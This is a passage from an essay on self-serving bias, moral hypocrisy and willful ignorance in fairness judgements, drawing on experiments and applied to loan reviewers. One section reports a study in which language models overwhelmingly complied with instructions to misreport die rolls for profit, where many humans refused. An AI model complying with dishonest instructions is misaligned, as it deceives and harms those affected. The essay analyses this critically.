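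### Stakeholders, spectators and self-deception

The mock lawsuit shows that the two sides disagree, but not which is further from an impartial view. Konow's own experiment in *Fair Shares* allowed that comparison by having both stakeholders and spectators divide money. The 360 participants were undergraduates at Loyola Marymount University. Each pair of students earned a joint sum by folding fundraising letters and putting them in envelopes. Either one of the pair or a spectator, who received a fixed $5, then divided the money.

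Konow also varied why the two members of a pair had earned different amounts. In some sessions, every letter earned 50 cents, so students who completed more letters earned more. In others, everyone completed ten letters, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one member of the pair with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45 cents. Konow expected impartial people to follow the meritocratic ideal of rewarding only what a person can influence, which here is the number of letters completed. When both people have completed ten letters, this ideal requires an equal split.

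| Who divided the money | Source of the difference in earnings | Fair share by letters | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectators | Letters completed | 49.1% | 49.4% |
| Stakeholders | Letters completed | 51.6% | 64.4% |
| Spectators | Arbitrary rate | 50.0% | 50.8% |
| Stakeholders | Arbitrary rate | 50.0% | 59.2% |
| The same stakeholders, dividing for two strangers | Arbitrary rate | 50.0% | 55.8% |

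For stakeholders dividing their own earnings, the last column gives the share they took. In the rows with an arbitrary rate, spectators decided how much to give the person with the higher rate, and 87.5% split the money equally. Since people with nothing to gain agreed so widely, the stakeholders' larger shares are hard to explain as an honest difference of principle.

Konow's model allows both for stakeholders who know that they are being unfair and for stakeholders who deceive themselves. A stakeholder chooses how much to take, *y*, and also how much to believe he deserves, φ (phi). His impartial view of what he deserves is η (eta). His satisfaction is:

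U = v(y) − f(y − φ) − c(φ − η)

The first term is the value of the money to him. The second is his discomfort at taking more than he believes is fair, and the third is the effort and unease of believing something other than his impartial view. The last two terms rise more and more steeply as the gap widens between what he takes and what he believes is fair, or between that belief and his impartial view.

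In a simplified case, a man divides €10, an impartial fair share is €5, and he values each euro equally. He takes y euros and believes that φ euros is his fair share. His score is y, minus 0.5 × (y − φ)² for the discomfort of taking more than he believes is fair, minus 0.25 × (φ − 5)² for deceiving himself. If he cannot change his belief that €5 is fair, he does best by taking €6, which gives him a score of 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. If he can change it, he does best by persuading himself that €7 is fair and taking €8, for a score of 8 − 0.5 − 1 = 6.5. He takes €2 more but feels no guiltier, because in both cases he takes €1 more than he believes is fair.

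To measure what stakeholders really believed was fair, Konow gave those with the higher arbitrary rate an unexpected second task. They had to divide money between two strangers, one with their own high rate and the other with their partner's low rate. They had nothing to gain this time, so the man in the example would give the first stranger €7, the amount he had persuaded himself was fair. Stakeholders who had taken an unfair share for themselves, 73% on average, gave the stranger with the high rate 59%. One of the self-deceivers wrote on a questionnaire, "For some reason I believed that I was getting more money for a reason."

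Of the 36 stakeholders, 31 behaved in ways the model allows. Fourteen were fair in both rounds. Five took too much for themselves but divided the strangers' money equally, so they apparently knew what was fair. Nine gave one stranger as much as they had taken themselves, and three gave one stranger more than half but less than they had taken. Konow attributes an average of 57% of the unfairness in this group to self-deception. This estimate is rough, because dividing the two averages for unfair stakeholders (9 points above half for the stranger, 23 for themselves) gives about 39%. Some people may also have repeated their first division to look consistent to the experimenter, who knew who they were. Almost a quarter of the unfair stakeholders doubted that their partner existed, which may have been sincere or another convenient belief.

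If Konow is right, a self-serving judgement can persist after the interest that produced it is gone. A loan reviewer who persuaded himself to be lenient while trying to meet a lending target might stay lenient after meeting it. People can also protect a convenient belief by avoiding information that would undermine it.

### When the tokens turn into euros

People can change their view of what is fair once they have a stake in the outcome. In an experiment by Luhan, Poulsen and Roos, participants who judged as outside observers generally thought people should keep what they earned by work and share what they received by luck. When the same participants had earned the money themselves, those with high earnings considered it fair to redistribute nothing, and those with low earnings preferred equal shares.

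*A matter of principle or a matter of money?* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2026) describes that experiment and reports a study of people who had a stake all along but did not know what it was worth. The 334 participants, almost all students, came from the University of Hamburg's volunteer pool and took part online in late 2020. They earned tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in a grid) and talent (a puzzle from an intelligence test). Each type of token had its own exchange rate, and participants knew only that each rate would be between 1 and 6 cents.

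The researchers then matched each participant with six others in turn. For each pair, the participant saw how many tokens of each type both people had and reported which division would be fair. A third party decided whether to leave the tokens alone, split them equally or transfer them to one of the two. Participants rated the fairness of the result from −3 (very unfair) to 3 (very fair), and separately rated their satisfaction with it. They learned only after giving these ratings which of the six pairs would determine their pay, and that luck tokens were worth 4 cents, effort tokens 2 cents and talent tokens 3 cents. They then rated the division for that pair again. The ratings did not affect anyone's pay, so participants could not gain by exaggerating.

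Before they knew the exchange rates, participants gave the division an average rating of 0.91, or "somewhat fair". Afterwards, those who had earned more raised their ratings and those who had earned less lowered them. Chugunova and Luhan estimated the effect with a regression that controls for each participant's first rating, the partner's payoff, and what the participant would have earned without redistribution or under their preferred division. Each extra euro raised the second fairness rating by about 0.11. Two participants who gave the same first rating but ended up €5 apart would therefore differ by about half a point on a scale spanning six points. Satisfaction rose more, by about 0.27 per euro, so participants did distinguish somewhat between liking an outcome and thinking it fair.

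The upward shift appeared whether or not the third party had moved tokens. When it had not, participants also seemed to resent what they had missed. Their second rating was about 0.11 lower for every euro that their preferred division would have brought them. The shift did not appear among the 140 people who had received exactly the division they called fair. In that group, higher earnings went with slightly lower ratings, but this result disappeared under a different statistical method. People who have already endorsed a division may have less reason to revise their view of it. These participants also had less room to raise their ratings, which already averaged 2.2 out of a possible 3.

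An egalitarian could reasonably change his rating of a division after learning the exchange rates. If one person holds 100 luck tokens and the other holds 100 effort tokens, they look equal until the first turns out to have €4 and the second €2. Chugunova and Luhan argue that the rates should not matter to someone who judges by principle, since they were the same for everybody and nobody's tokens changed. Their regression accounts for the partner's payoff, which reduces the problem, but a group of spectators rating the same divisions before and after learning the rates would have been a better check. Participants also learned the exchange rates and which pair counted at the same time, so the shift may partly reflect the discovery that this division would be paid out.

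Still, everyone in the experiment already knew that more tokens meant more money. A bonus could have little influence on the judgement of a bank's reviewers while they have only a vague idea of how it works, and considerable influence once each of them sees a running total in euros. Nobody has tested this on reviewers, but the experiment gives some reason to expect it.

### Experts who believed one side had hired them

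A loan reviewer decides on his employer's behalf, and people can come to favour a side even when none of their own money is at stake. Stark and Milyavsky randomly assigned 468 law students to represent the plaintiff or the defendant in a simulated injury case. They note that earlier research had found self-serving judgements of fairness among lawyers and law students acting for a client.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested people whose professional ethics demand impartiality. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two standard instruments for assessing offenders, in return for some paid consulting later. The PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist, relies heavily on the expert's own judgement, while the Static-99R is more structured.

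According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 108 experts came back about three weeks later to score the files of sex offenders for $100 each. A lawyer talked to them for 15 minutes, telling half that he was working for the prosecution and the other half that he was working for the defence, and then left. All the experts then scored the same three main files, which came from real past cases. Only four guessed that the consulting job was fake.

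The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores. On the PCL-R, their average was about three points higher for each of the three main files. The researchers also paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, as might happen at trial, and in 29% of these pairs the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that ordinary variation in scoring should produce such a gap less than 3% of the time. Across the files and instruments, the largest difference between the two sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average prosecution expert in that case scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence experts did.

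In real trials the two sides' experts also disagree, but lawyers can choose experts whose views they like. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, a later paper on the same problem, points out that records of actual cases cannot explain why experts are partial. In the experiment, the researchers assigned each expert to a side. No expert earned more by giving a higher or lower score, although some may have hoped for more work from the same lawyer. Auditors paid by the firms they audit have a stronger incentive of this kind.

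The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that not every expert leaned towards the side that had supposedly hired them. But the experts were poor judges of which of them had done so. When Murrie and Boccaccini sent them the results, public-sector experts suspected private practitioners, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones. The participants in the mock lawsuit had been just as confident that the problem lay with the other side.

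The study is only indirect evidence about moral judgement, because a risk score estimates danger, not fairness. It does suggest that partiality does most damage where assessments are more subjective. The two sides differed more on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R, which, as Palo Alto University points out, requires less subjective judgement. Similarly, a loan reviewer has much more room to favour the bank when deciding whether an illness excuses missed payments than when counting them.

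### Judging a machine that helps or hurts

People's interests also affect how they judge whoever made the decision. *Egocentrism shapes moral judgements* (Bocian, Baryla and Wojciszke, 2020) describes an experiment in a university library, where a librarian either collected students' fines for overdue books or broke the rules and waived them. Students whose fines were waived judged her decision more moral than students who had to pay did. Bocian and colleagues think that people come to like someone who benefits them and then judge that person's conduct more kindly. In a related laboratory experiment, where participants could profit from a partner's cheating, the bias disappeared when the researchers had first made them dislike the partner.

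If people forgive an unfair favour because they like whoever did it, they should be less forgiving of a machine, which they are less likely to warm to. Miazek and Bocian (2025), in *When AI is fairer than humans*, tested this in three experiments with 1,880 Americans. Participants evaluated financial decisions, made by a person or an AI, that benefited them, harmed them or left them unaffected. In the first two experiments, they judged a decider who unfairly benefited them to be fairer and more moral than one who unfairly benefited somebody else. In the third, they preferred an unfair decider who benefited them to a fair one who cost them money.

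Self-interest biased judgements of both the AI and the person, but it biased judgements of the AI less. In the second and third experiments, participants liked the AI less than the person and thought it had less of a mind, and these differences statistically accounted for the weaker bias. This supports the explanation based on liking but doesn't prove it, because something else about AI could affect both how much people like it and how they judge it.

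Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, found a similar difference from the other direction, by looking mainly at bad news. They ran six experiments with 2,794 people in all. In the first two, participants imagined a dispute with a colleague at work, which either a human resources manager or an AI system settled for or against them. They then rated the decider's fairness on a seven-point scale. An unfavourable decision lowered the rating in every condition, but by less when it came from the AI:

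| Experiment | Drop in the manager's fairness rating | Drop in the AI's fairness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Interns in dispute over credit and a job offer (177 students in Asia) | 1.84 points | 0.89 points |
| Employees in dispute over a bonus (421 US adults) | 2.35 points | 1.51 points |

Participants rated the manager and the AI about equally when the decision went in their favour, but rated the AI higher when it went against them, by 0.72 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. The same pattern appeared in two experiments about a driver who had caused an accident while speeding, the first with 248 Americans and the second with 638 people from other countries. Participants considered the AI fairer than the manager if it dismissed the driver, but not if it suspended him or let him off. Because they thought the AI fairer, they were more willing to accept the dismissal and stay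 committed to the company.

In the fifth experiment, students faced a real but minor setback. After a practice round of clicking on dots, all 218 learned that an AI or a research assistant had found their performance unsatisfactory and that they had to do five more rounds. They considered the AI fairer, apparently because it seemed unemotional. Students who thought the decision-maker was fairer also scored somewhat higher in the final round, which Choi and Chao take as a sign of effort.

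In the last experiment, with 1,092 participants, some people read a warning that an AI can learn to copy the biases of human managers. The warning seems to have cut the AI's lead over the manager roughly in half, from about 0.29 to 0.16 points on a seven-point scale, although Choi and Chao conclude that it removed the lead. They coded the three groups so that each coefficient compares a group with the average of all three. The ordinary AI was 0.14 points above that average and the AI with the warning was 0.01 above it, so the manager was about 0.15 below. All of these differences are small, and much smaller than the effect of winning or losing the dispute.

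Other studies disagree with each other about whether people prefer decisions from machines. *Thumbs Up or Down*, a set of eleven studies, found that consumers were less pleased by a favourable decision when an algorithm made it, but that this made less difference when the decision was unfavourable. Choi and Chao suggest that people seeking something new from a company, such as acceptance as a customer, focus more on who grants it, whereas employees with something to lose focus more on who takes it away. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions* reports a University of Portsmouth study of redistribution, in which 60% of participants preferred an AI to a person to make the decision but rated its decisions as less fair.

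These results are less contradictory than they seem. *Thumbs Up or Down* found that people reacted less positively to good news when it came from an algorithm rather than a person, and Choi and Chao found that they reacted less negatively to bad news from an algorithm. In both cases, the outcome affected people's reactions less when a machine was responsible, as Miazek and Bocian also found. A bank that uses complaints to find unfair refusals might therefore receive fewer complaints about its software than about its staff, even if both were equally unfair. Self-interest can also affect how people assign blame. According to the title of Dong and Bocian's *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (2023), people hold AI responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's.

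Most of Choi and Chao's participants only imagined the dispute, yet imagining a lost bonus lowered the manager's rating by more than two points. Bocian and colleagues, by contrast, report that the bias vanished when people only imagined the librarian waiving their fine, and that these people condemned her more harshly than the students who had really benefited. One possible reason for the difference is that the librarian had clearly broken a rule, while the workplace dispute left open who deserved the bonus. Participants who lost could therefore reasonably conclude that the manager had got it wrong, and that may explain some of what looks like self-interest in their ratings.

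### How much room principles leave for self-interest

One could reasonably argue that self-serving bias in fairness judgements is real but limited, and that principles still account for most of each judgement. Konow's stakeholders took about 68 cents more for every extra dollar that their letters entitled them to, and about 45% took exactly their fair share. His *Blind Spots* compares nine experiments with real money and finds that people trade fairness off against self-interest without giving up either. It also finds that information relevant to fairness tends to reduce bias overall, even though people use some of it selectively. In Chugunova and Luhan's regression, a participant's first rating predicted the second far better than money did.

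The regression is weaker support for this than it appears. A difference of one point in the first rating went with a difference of 0.81 in the second, so people's ratings were stable, but that doesn't make them principled. Participants knew from the start how many tokens they had won or lost, and their first rating may already have been self-serving. Konow's comparison with spectators is more informative. When earnings depended on the number of letters, that number explained about 63% of the variation in how spectators divided the money, and 98% when a different form made them work out the amounts themselves. It explained only about a quarter of the variation among stakeholders. Principles limited what most stakeholders took, but having a stake made their decisions much harder to predict from the merits of the case.

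The limits also depend on the case. Partiality was greater on the more subjective checklist, and the Pennsylvania negotiators disagreed more when they had a wider range of salaries to choose from. Reviewers are most useful in such cases, where the rules don't settle the matter and somebody has to weigh an illness against a missed payment. A bank would be unwise to assume that a reviewer who is reliable on simple files is equally impartial on difficult ones.

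A small bias matters more across many decisions than in any one of them. Suppose a reviewer who sets compensation for wronged customers awards €5 too little on average, because the money comes out of his department's budget. His awards also vary unsystematically, with a standard deviation of €16. In a single case, this noise accounts for most of his expected squared error (256, against 25 for the bias), so it matters more to the customer than the bias does. But if his errors are independent, the standard deviation of his average award over 100 customers is only €1.60. The bias is still €5, and the department has saved about €500 at the customers' expense.

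## Moral hypocrisy and avoiding inconvenient information

People who stand to gain often change their view of what is fair. Others keep their view but find a way to avoid acting on it. A reviewer may sincerely believe that illness excuses a missed payment, yet leave the medical letter in the file unopened because he would then have to excuse the payment. Psychologists began studying this kind of avoidance in the 1990s, using coin-flip experiments.

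### The coin and the mirror

Daniel Batson and his colleagues asked each participant to assign two tasks, one to themselves and one to a stranger. The better task offered a chance to win raffle tickets, while the other was dull and offered nothing. The stranger did not exist, so every participant got to choose. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, Kobrynowicz and colleagues, 1997) reports that 16 of 20 people took the better task when the instructions did not mention morality, although only one said afterwards that this was moral.

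In the second experiment, the instructions suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants flipped it, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten flippers only about 1% of the time. In the third experiment, participants could let the experimenter assign the tasks instead, and they accepted the assignment more readily when they got the better task.

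*Social Observation and Moral Hypocrisy* (Defever, 2016) reports that 85–90% of those who flipped the coin across the series of experiments took the better task. They also rated their decision as more moral than did people who took the better task without flipping. Since about half of the flippers should win honestly, these figures imply that most of those who lost ignored the coin. If 90 out of 100 flippers take the better task, including all 50 winners, then 40 of the 50 losers must have ignored the result.

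In *Moral Hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999) considered two ways people might cheat on the coin toss and still think well of themselves. They may misperceive what they did as moral, for example by deciding after the toss that heads meant the better task for them. Or they may avoid comparing what they did with their own standards. Labelling the sides of the coin rules out the first, but people with a labelled coin still cheated. A mirror seemed to prevent the second. Half of the people who flipped the coin while facing one took the better task, as they would if everyone obeyed the coin. The researchers thought the mirror made people aware of themselves and of the gap between their conduct and their standards.

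The coin result has held up better than the mirror result. Defever repeated the procedure with Batson's materials and 161 students at Michigan State University. Some sat in a booth with no visible mirror, some faced one large mirror, and some had mirrors all around them. Of the 81 who flipped the coin, about 70% took the better task, with little difference between the three groups (68%, 73% and 70%). Defever's coin was labelled, unlike the one in the original mirror study, so this was not an exact repetition. Still, a bank should not expect much from reminders meant to make its reviewers more self-aware.

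Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three online versions in which people divided two arithmetic tasks, one taking 5 minutes and the other 20. The last column below gives an estimate, calculated as before, of how many losers ignored the result.

| Experiment | People who used the coin or randomizer | Took the better task | Estimated share of losers who cheated |
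|---|---|---|---|
| Batson, 1997 | 10 | 90% | 80% |
| Defever, 2016 | 81 | 70% | 41% |
| Dong, own coin | 101 | 68% | 37% |
| Dong, computer randomizer | 233 | 88% | 76% |
| Dong, own coin | 242 | 69% | 39% |

Cheating was common in every experiment, but in three of the four later ones the rate was about half that estimated from Batson's first ten coin flippers. Oddly, people cheated most with the computer's randomizer, which offered less privacy than a coin at home. Dong and colleagues made some participants feel morally superior to others. These participants were less likely to take the short task openly, but no less likely to cheat once they had agreed to use the randomizer.

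Researchers disagree about whether the cheats fool themselves. Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002), in *Moral hypocrisy*, tested whether people who flipped the coin felt more moral only because some of them had won honestly, and found no support for this. Defever's data, however, suggest that flipping did little to make the cheats feel more moral. He filmed the tosses, so he knew who had won. On a nine-point scale, people who won and took the better task rated the morality of their decision at 7.7. Those who lost and took it anyway rated theirs at 5.1, not much above the 4.3 of those who took it without flipping.

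In *Moral hypocrisy*, Lönnqvist, Irlenbusch and Walkowitz (2014) let people use a coin to determine payoffs in a dictator game. People were willing to use it only if they could fudge the result, which suggests that they knew in advance what they might do. Konow's stakeholders, by contrast, often seemed to believe that the unfair shares they had taken were fair. Both kinds of people probably exist, and they call for different remedies. Checking a reviewer's work may stop him if he knows that he is cutting corners, but it may not if he has convinced himself that he is doing nothing wrong.

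### Judging oneself and judging others

Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno compared how people judge their own selfish acts with how they judge the same acts by others. In their 2008 experiment, participants could assign themselves a task or let a computer assign it at random. One task was a short survey and a picture game, and the other was logic puzzles and tedious mental rotation. Jones (2011) gives their lengths as 10 and 45 minutes. Nearly everyone chose the short task, although accounts differ on the share. The philosophy blog post *working to ignore our vice* (2008) gives 93%, while Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* gives 85% of 42 people. These participants considered their choice fair, but another 43 people who watched a stranger make the same choice considered it unfair.

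The gap disappeared when participants had to remember long strings of numbers while making their judgement, and they condemned their own choice as much as a stranger's. DeSteno told Northeastern University that hypocrisy "emerges from deliberative processes". On this view, people see at once that they have been unfair, and need time and attention to excuse it. This casts doubt on the idea that reviewers will be fairer if they have more time to think, though a loan reviewer usually judges other people's conduct and has less of his own to excuse.

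Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, found a similar pattern among 150 Chinese students, who rated how acceptable various misdeeds would be if they committed them and if someone else did. Students given an easy memory task were more lenient towards themselves by about 0.50 points on average. Distracting students with a difficult memory task reduced this gap to 0.03 points, while tiring others beforehand with a task requiring self-control increased it to 1.01. These differences are very large for groups of about 50 people judging imaginary misdeeds, so they need confirming in a bigger study.

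An earlier experiment by Valdesolo and DeSteno (2007) found that people forgave members of their own group as readily as they forgave themselves, even when the groups were newly formed, according to Northeastern University (2007). Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel (2024) did not get the same result when they repeated it online with 610 people instead of the original 76, in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy: Social Groups and the Flexibility of Virtue”*. Participants estimated the number of dots on a screen, joined a group of "overestimators" or "underestimators", and chatted with other participants. They then judged how fairly someone had assigned an 8-minute picture task and 20 minutes of hard logic problems.

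Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy* reports that participants generally considered members of the other group as fair as themselves and their own group. Only those who identified strongly with their group favoured it. These results weaken the evidence that people are lenient towards both themselves and their group. In a second experiment, 606 Democrats and Republicans judged members of the other party more harshly, although the tasks had nothing to do with politics. The online replication may have been less engaging than the original, but it had eight times as many participants, and FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists it as a failed replication. It did not test the 2008 experiment or its memory task.

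These task-assignment experiments all compare people who judge themselves with different people who judge others. Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation*, instead followed the same 61 people over time. Participants first chose between giving a stranger more electric shocks for more money and giving fewer shocks for less money. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy it was to choose more shocks, without knowing that the choices were the same ones they had faced.

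The researchers multiplied the blame a person assigned to each harmful choice by the estimated probability that the person would make it, and summed the results. By this measure, 97% of participants were hypocrites to some degree. But someone who strongly condemns taking the money and would take it one time in ten also scores above zero, so we can't infer much from this figure about how many people have a serious double standard. The differences between participants are more informative. Those with higher scores were less willing than others to squeeze a handle hard to earn money for a stranger, but about as willing to do it for themselves.

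Hypocrites may still care about the principle they break. In an earlier analysis of the same data, people with higher scores reported more guilt and conflict when making their choices. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) report in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that in several studies of this kind, people on average demanded more money to give a stranger extra shocks than to receive them themselves.

### A button that nobody has to press

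A person can also avoid the conflict between money and principle through willful ignorance, which means declining easily available information about how one's choice affects others. In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang introduced the standard test, a dictator game with hidden information. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews the research that followed.

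The dictator chooses between option A, which pays him $6, and option B, which pays him $5. The other person gets $1 or $5, depending on which of two versions of the game they are playing:

| Version | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Interests conflict | Dictator $6, other person $1 | Dictator $5, other person $5 |
| Interests agree | Dictator $6, other person $5 | Dictator $5, other person $1 |

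The dictator doesn't know which version of the game he is in, but he can find out for free by clicking a button. Dictators in a comparison group know from the start that their interests conflict with the recipient's. In the original experiment, 44% of the dictators who could click the button made their choice without clicking it.

Ignorance makes the selfish option easy to defend. If the two versions are equally likely, the other person gets $3 on average whichever option an uninformed dictator picks, so he would be giving up a dollar for nothing by choosing B. A dictator who clicks can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they agree, so that the other person always gets $5. Compared with always choosing A, this costs him 50 cents on average and gains the other person $2.

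The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot explain why someone who would share if he knew the payoffs would prefer not to know them. A man with a β of 0.5 minds being ahead fairly strongly. When his interests conflict with the other person's, option A gives him a score of 6 − 0.5 × 5 = 3.5 and B gives him 5, so he chooses B. When their interests align, A gives him 5.5. His average score is 5.25 if he clicks to reveal the payoffs, but only 4.5 if he chooses A without clicking. Clicking also gives a higher average score to anyone else with a β above 0.2, the level above which people prefer B in the conflict version. People who would share but don't click must care about something besides who gets what, such as how they see themselves, or they haven't thought about the button.

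*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid it than when the experimenter provided it.

If the whole 15.6-point drop in altruism came from the 40% who avoided the information, about 39% of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have acted altruistically had they known. Most of the others would have been selfish anyway. The estimate is rough because the averages come from experiments with different designs, but it suggests that only a minority of people who avoid the information leave someone else worse off by doing so.

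### Excuse or inattention

The 40% figure includes everyone who didn't look, whatever the reason. To separate excuse-seeking from inattention, researchers can compare people who click to get the information with people who are given it automatically. If those who don't click are merely inattentive, the two groups should be about equally generous. If they are looking for an excuse, those who click should be the more generous group, because it excludes the excuse-seekers. Vu and colleagues say only that their evidence is consistent with people seeking excuses to keep a positive image of themselves.

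Grossman and Hua discuss other experiments on the same question. In one by Grossman, participants were most likely to stay ignorant of the payoffs when ignorance was the default. Fewer did so when they had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and fewer still when the game revealed the payoffs unless they objected. Inattention could also produce this pattern, but participants readily overcame a default of ignorance when not knowing no longer gave them an excuse to be selfish, so they had evidently noticed that they could reveal the payoffs. In some studies, people also stayed ignorant when it cost them money, which is hard to attribute to laziness.

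Even so, Grossman and Hua think that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable portion of the ignorance. The rate of ignorance ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 published studies, with a median of 44%, and researchers found no effect in some Norwegian samples, in some donation experiments and in games that depend on trust. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Putting the decision to look and the decision about money on separate screens substantially reduced ignorance in one experiment, but the layout made almost no difference in an earlier one. Time pressure increased ignorance, while appeals to empathy and labelling the choice as corrupt had no effect.

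A bank therefore can't infer from a laboratory percentage how many of its reviewers would avoid reading a medical letter. The findings on defaults are more useful, because a bank decides what its reviewers see first.

### Vague instructions to a machine

People can also avoid responsibility by giving a machine a goal and not asking how the machine will reach it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants rolled a die privately ten times and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting a six every time would earn 60.

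Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine in one of three ways. They could write a rule stating what to report for each number, choose one of three sets of examples for training the machine, or turn a dial with seven settings from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In the first experiment, with 597 people, the researchers assigned everyone to a method. In the second, with 801, those offered a machine could still report for themselves, and about half did. The results were almost the same in both:

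| How people reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

A person who writes a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six" knows they are asking for a false report, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. But even the explicit rules led to more cheating than having people report the rolls themselves, which Köbis and colleagues hadn't expected.

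The 15% figure exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because only people who chose the most accurate setting counted as honest. Someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat, and some people may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people. It also matters that only the experimenter lost money when participants cheated on the die. A later experiment used a tax-evasion task in which cheating harmed others.

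When participants gave instructions in ordinary language, they didn't ask for significantly more cheating from a machine than from a person. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, although they earned more by complying. The language models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, overwhelmingly complied. Explicitly banning cheating in the specific task reduced their compliance most, but usually did not eliminate it. These models are now well out of date, and current ones may respond differently.

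The human refusals count in favour of human oversight. Suppose a bank's manager tells its software to minimise losses, and the software starts refusing people with a history of illness. The manager never asked for that and can say so. A reviewer who can see what the software is doing might object, as half of Köbis's human agents did when they were plainly asked to cheat. But the reviewer may see only that an applicant has a low score.

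Delegation can also make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. The effect probably depends on what the machine lets people avoid. Someone who turns a dial marked "profit" doesn't have to face the lie that results. A machine that contributes on someone's behalf may make it easier for them to stick to a plan.

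### Sharing the blame

People may also blame a machine when a decision goes wrong. Dong and Bocian studied this in three experiments with 1,259 people. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that either they or someone called Alex had set a self-driving Tesla to its "Assertive" mode and the car had hit a pedestrian. They rated how bad the owner should feel and how much blame the owner deserved, both from −50 to 50.

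Participants gave themselves an average of −32.6 and Alex −36.0. They also attributed slightly more agency to the car when it was their own (3.9 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale). Dong and Bocian used this attributed agency as an indirect measure of the car's responsibility. In their second experiment, which involved AI advice on dividing money, they varied the AI's responsibility directly and again found that it helped to explain people's leniency towards themselves. In the third, participants were similarly lenient towards members of their own group.

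These numbers do not fully support the words "but not others'" in the paper's title. People attributed some agency to Alex's car too, and they blamed themselves nearly as much as they blamed Alex. The imagined accident was also serious and clearly connected to the driver's choice of mode. A reviewer who lets a wrongful refusal stand has a better excuse, because the software made the decision first and he only failed to stop it. That could make the tendency stronger in his case, but the experiment didn't test this.

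### Reviewers who can leave the file closed

Few of these participants were doing anything like a reviewer's job. They divided money, tasks or blame, mostly with strangers, and had no professional duty to find out the facts. A loan reviewer does, which should make ignorance a weaker excuse. But pressing the button in the hidden-information game took almost no effort, while reading a loan file may take half an hour. A reviewer who skips it may simply have forty more files to get through. Workplace records of people who approve decisions without reading them are more direct evidence, though they rarely include the reason.

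It is still reasonable to design a review system on the assumption that some people will avoid inconvenient facts if they can. If the reviewer's screen shows the software's refusal and a "confirm" button, with the applicant's explanation behind a link, the reviewer won't see the explanation by default. A bank could show the explanation first and require the reviewer to respond to it before he decides. The experiments on defaults suggest that more reviewers would then learn about the illness, but not that they would give it proper weight. Everyone who lost the coin toss knew the result, and in most of the later experiments roughly four in ten still took the better task.

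## When the same case gets a different answer

A reviewer with no personal stake in the outcome may still refuse someone on Monday whom he would have approved on Thursday. Researchers study this kind of inconsistency by removing any such stake and varying only the day, the order of the cases, the wording or the surroundings.

### The same kidney patients over two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs of patients were new, but six came back in every session. To make these repeats harder to recognise, the researchers swapped the patients' positions on the screen and shuffled the order of their details. They ran two studies and analysed the responses of people who had made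 at least 300 choices, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

Three of the six repeated pairs were meant to be easy. In the second study, nearly everyone agreed on these, and people stuck to their usual answer at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided people. In one, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had an elderly dependent. Patient B would gain 20 years and could work twice as many hours, but had waited only 3 years, had no dependents and was obese. People chose A about 53% of the time. On the three divisive pairs, people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues put the rate for controversial cases at 10–18% across the two studies, although the averages for individual pairs range only from about 10% to 14%.

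Careless clicking explains little of this inconsistency. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice in a pop-up window, and they went back to change their choice less than 2% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered each of the six pairs the same way every time.

The researchers measured response stability separately for each person and each repeated case:

response stability = times the person gave their more frequent answer ÷ times they saw the case

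Response instability is the share of a person's answers that differ from their more common answer. Someone who sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses Patient A eight times is 80% stable and 20% unstable. Her decisions conflict more often than 20% of the time, however. If she chooses A with a probability of 0.8 each time, two separate decisions about the pair will conflict 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. Instability can't exceed 50%, and even a person who tosses a coin usually scores below that, because one answer tends to come up more often by luck. Over six showings, a coin-tosser's instability averages about 34%.

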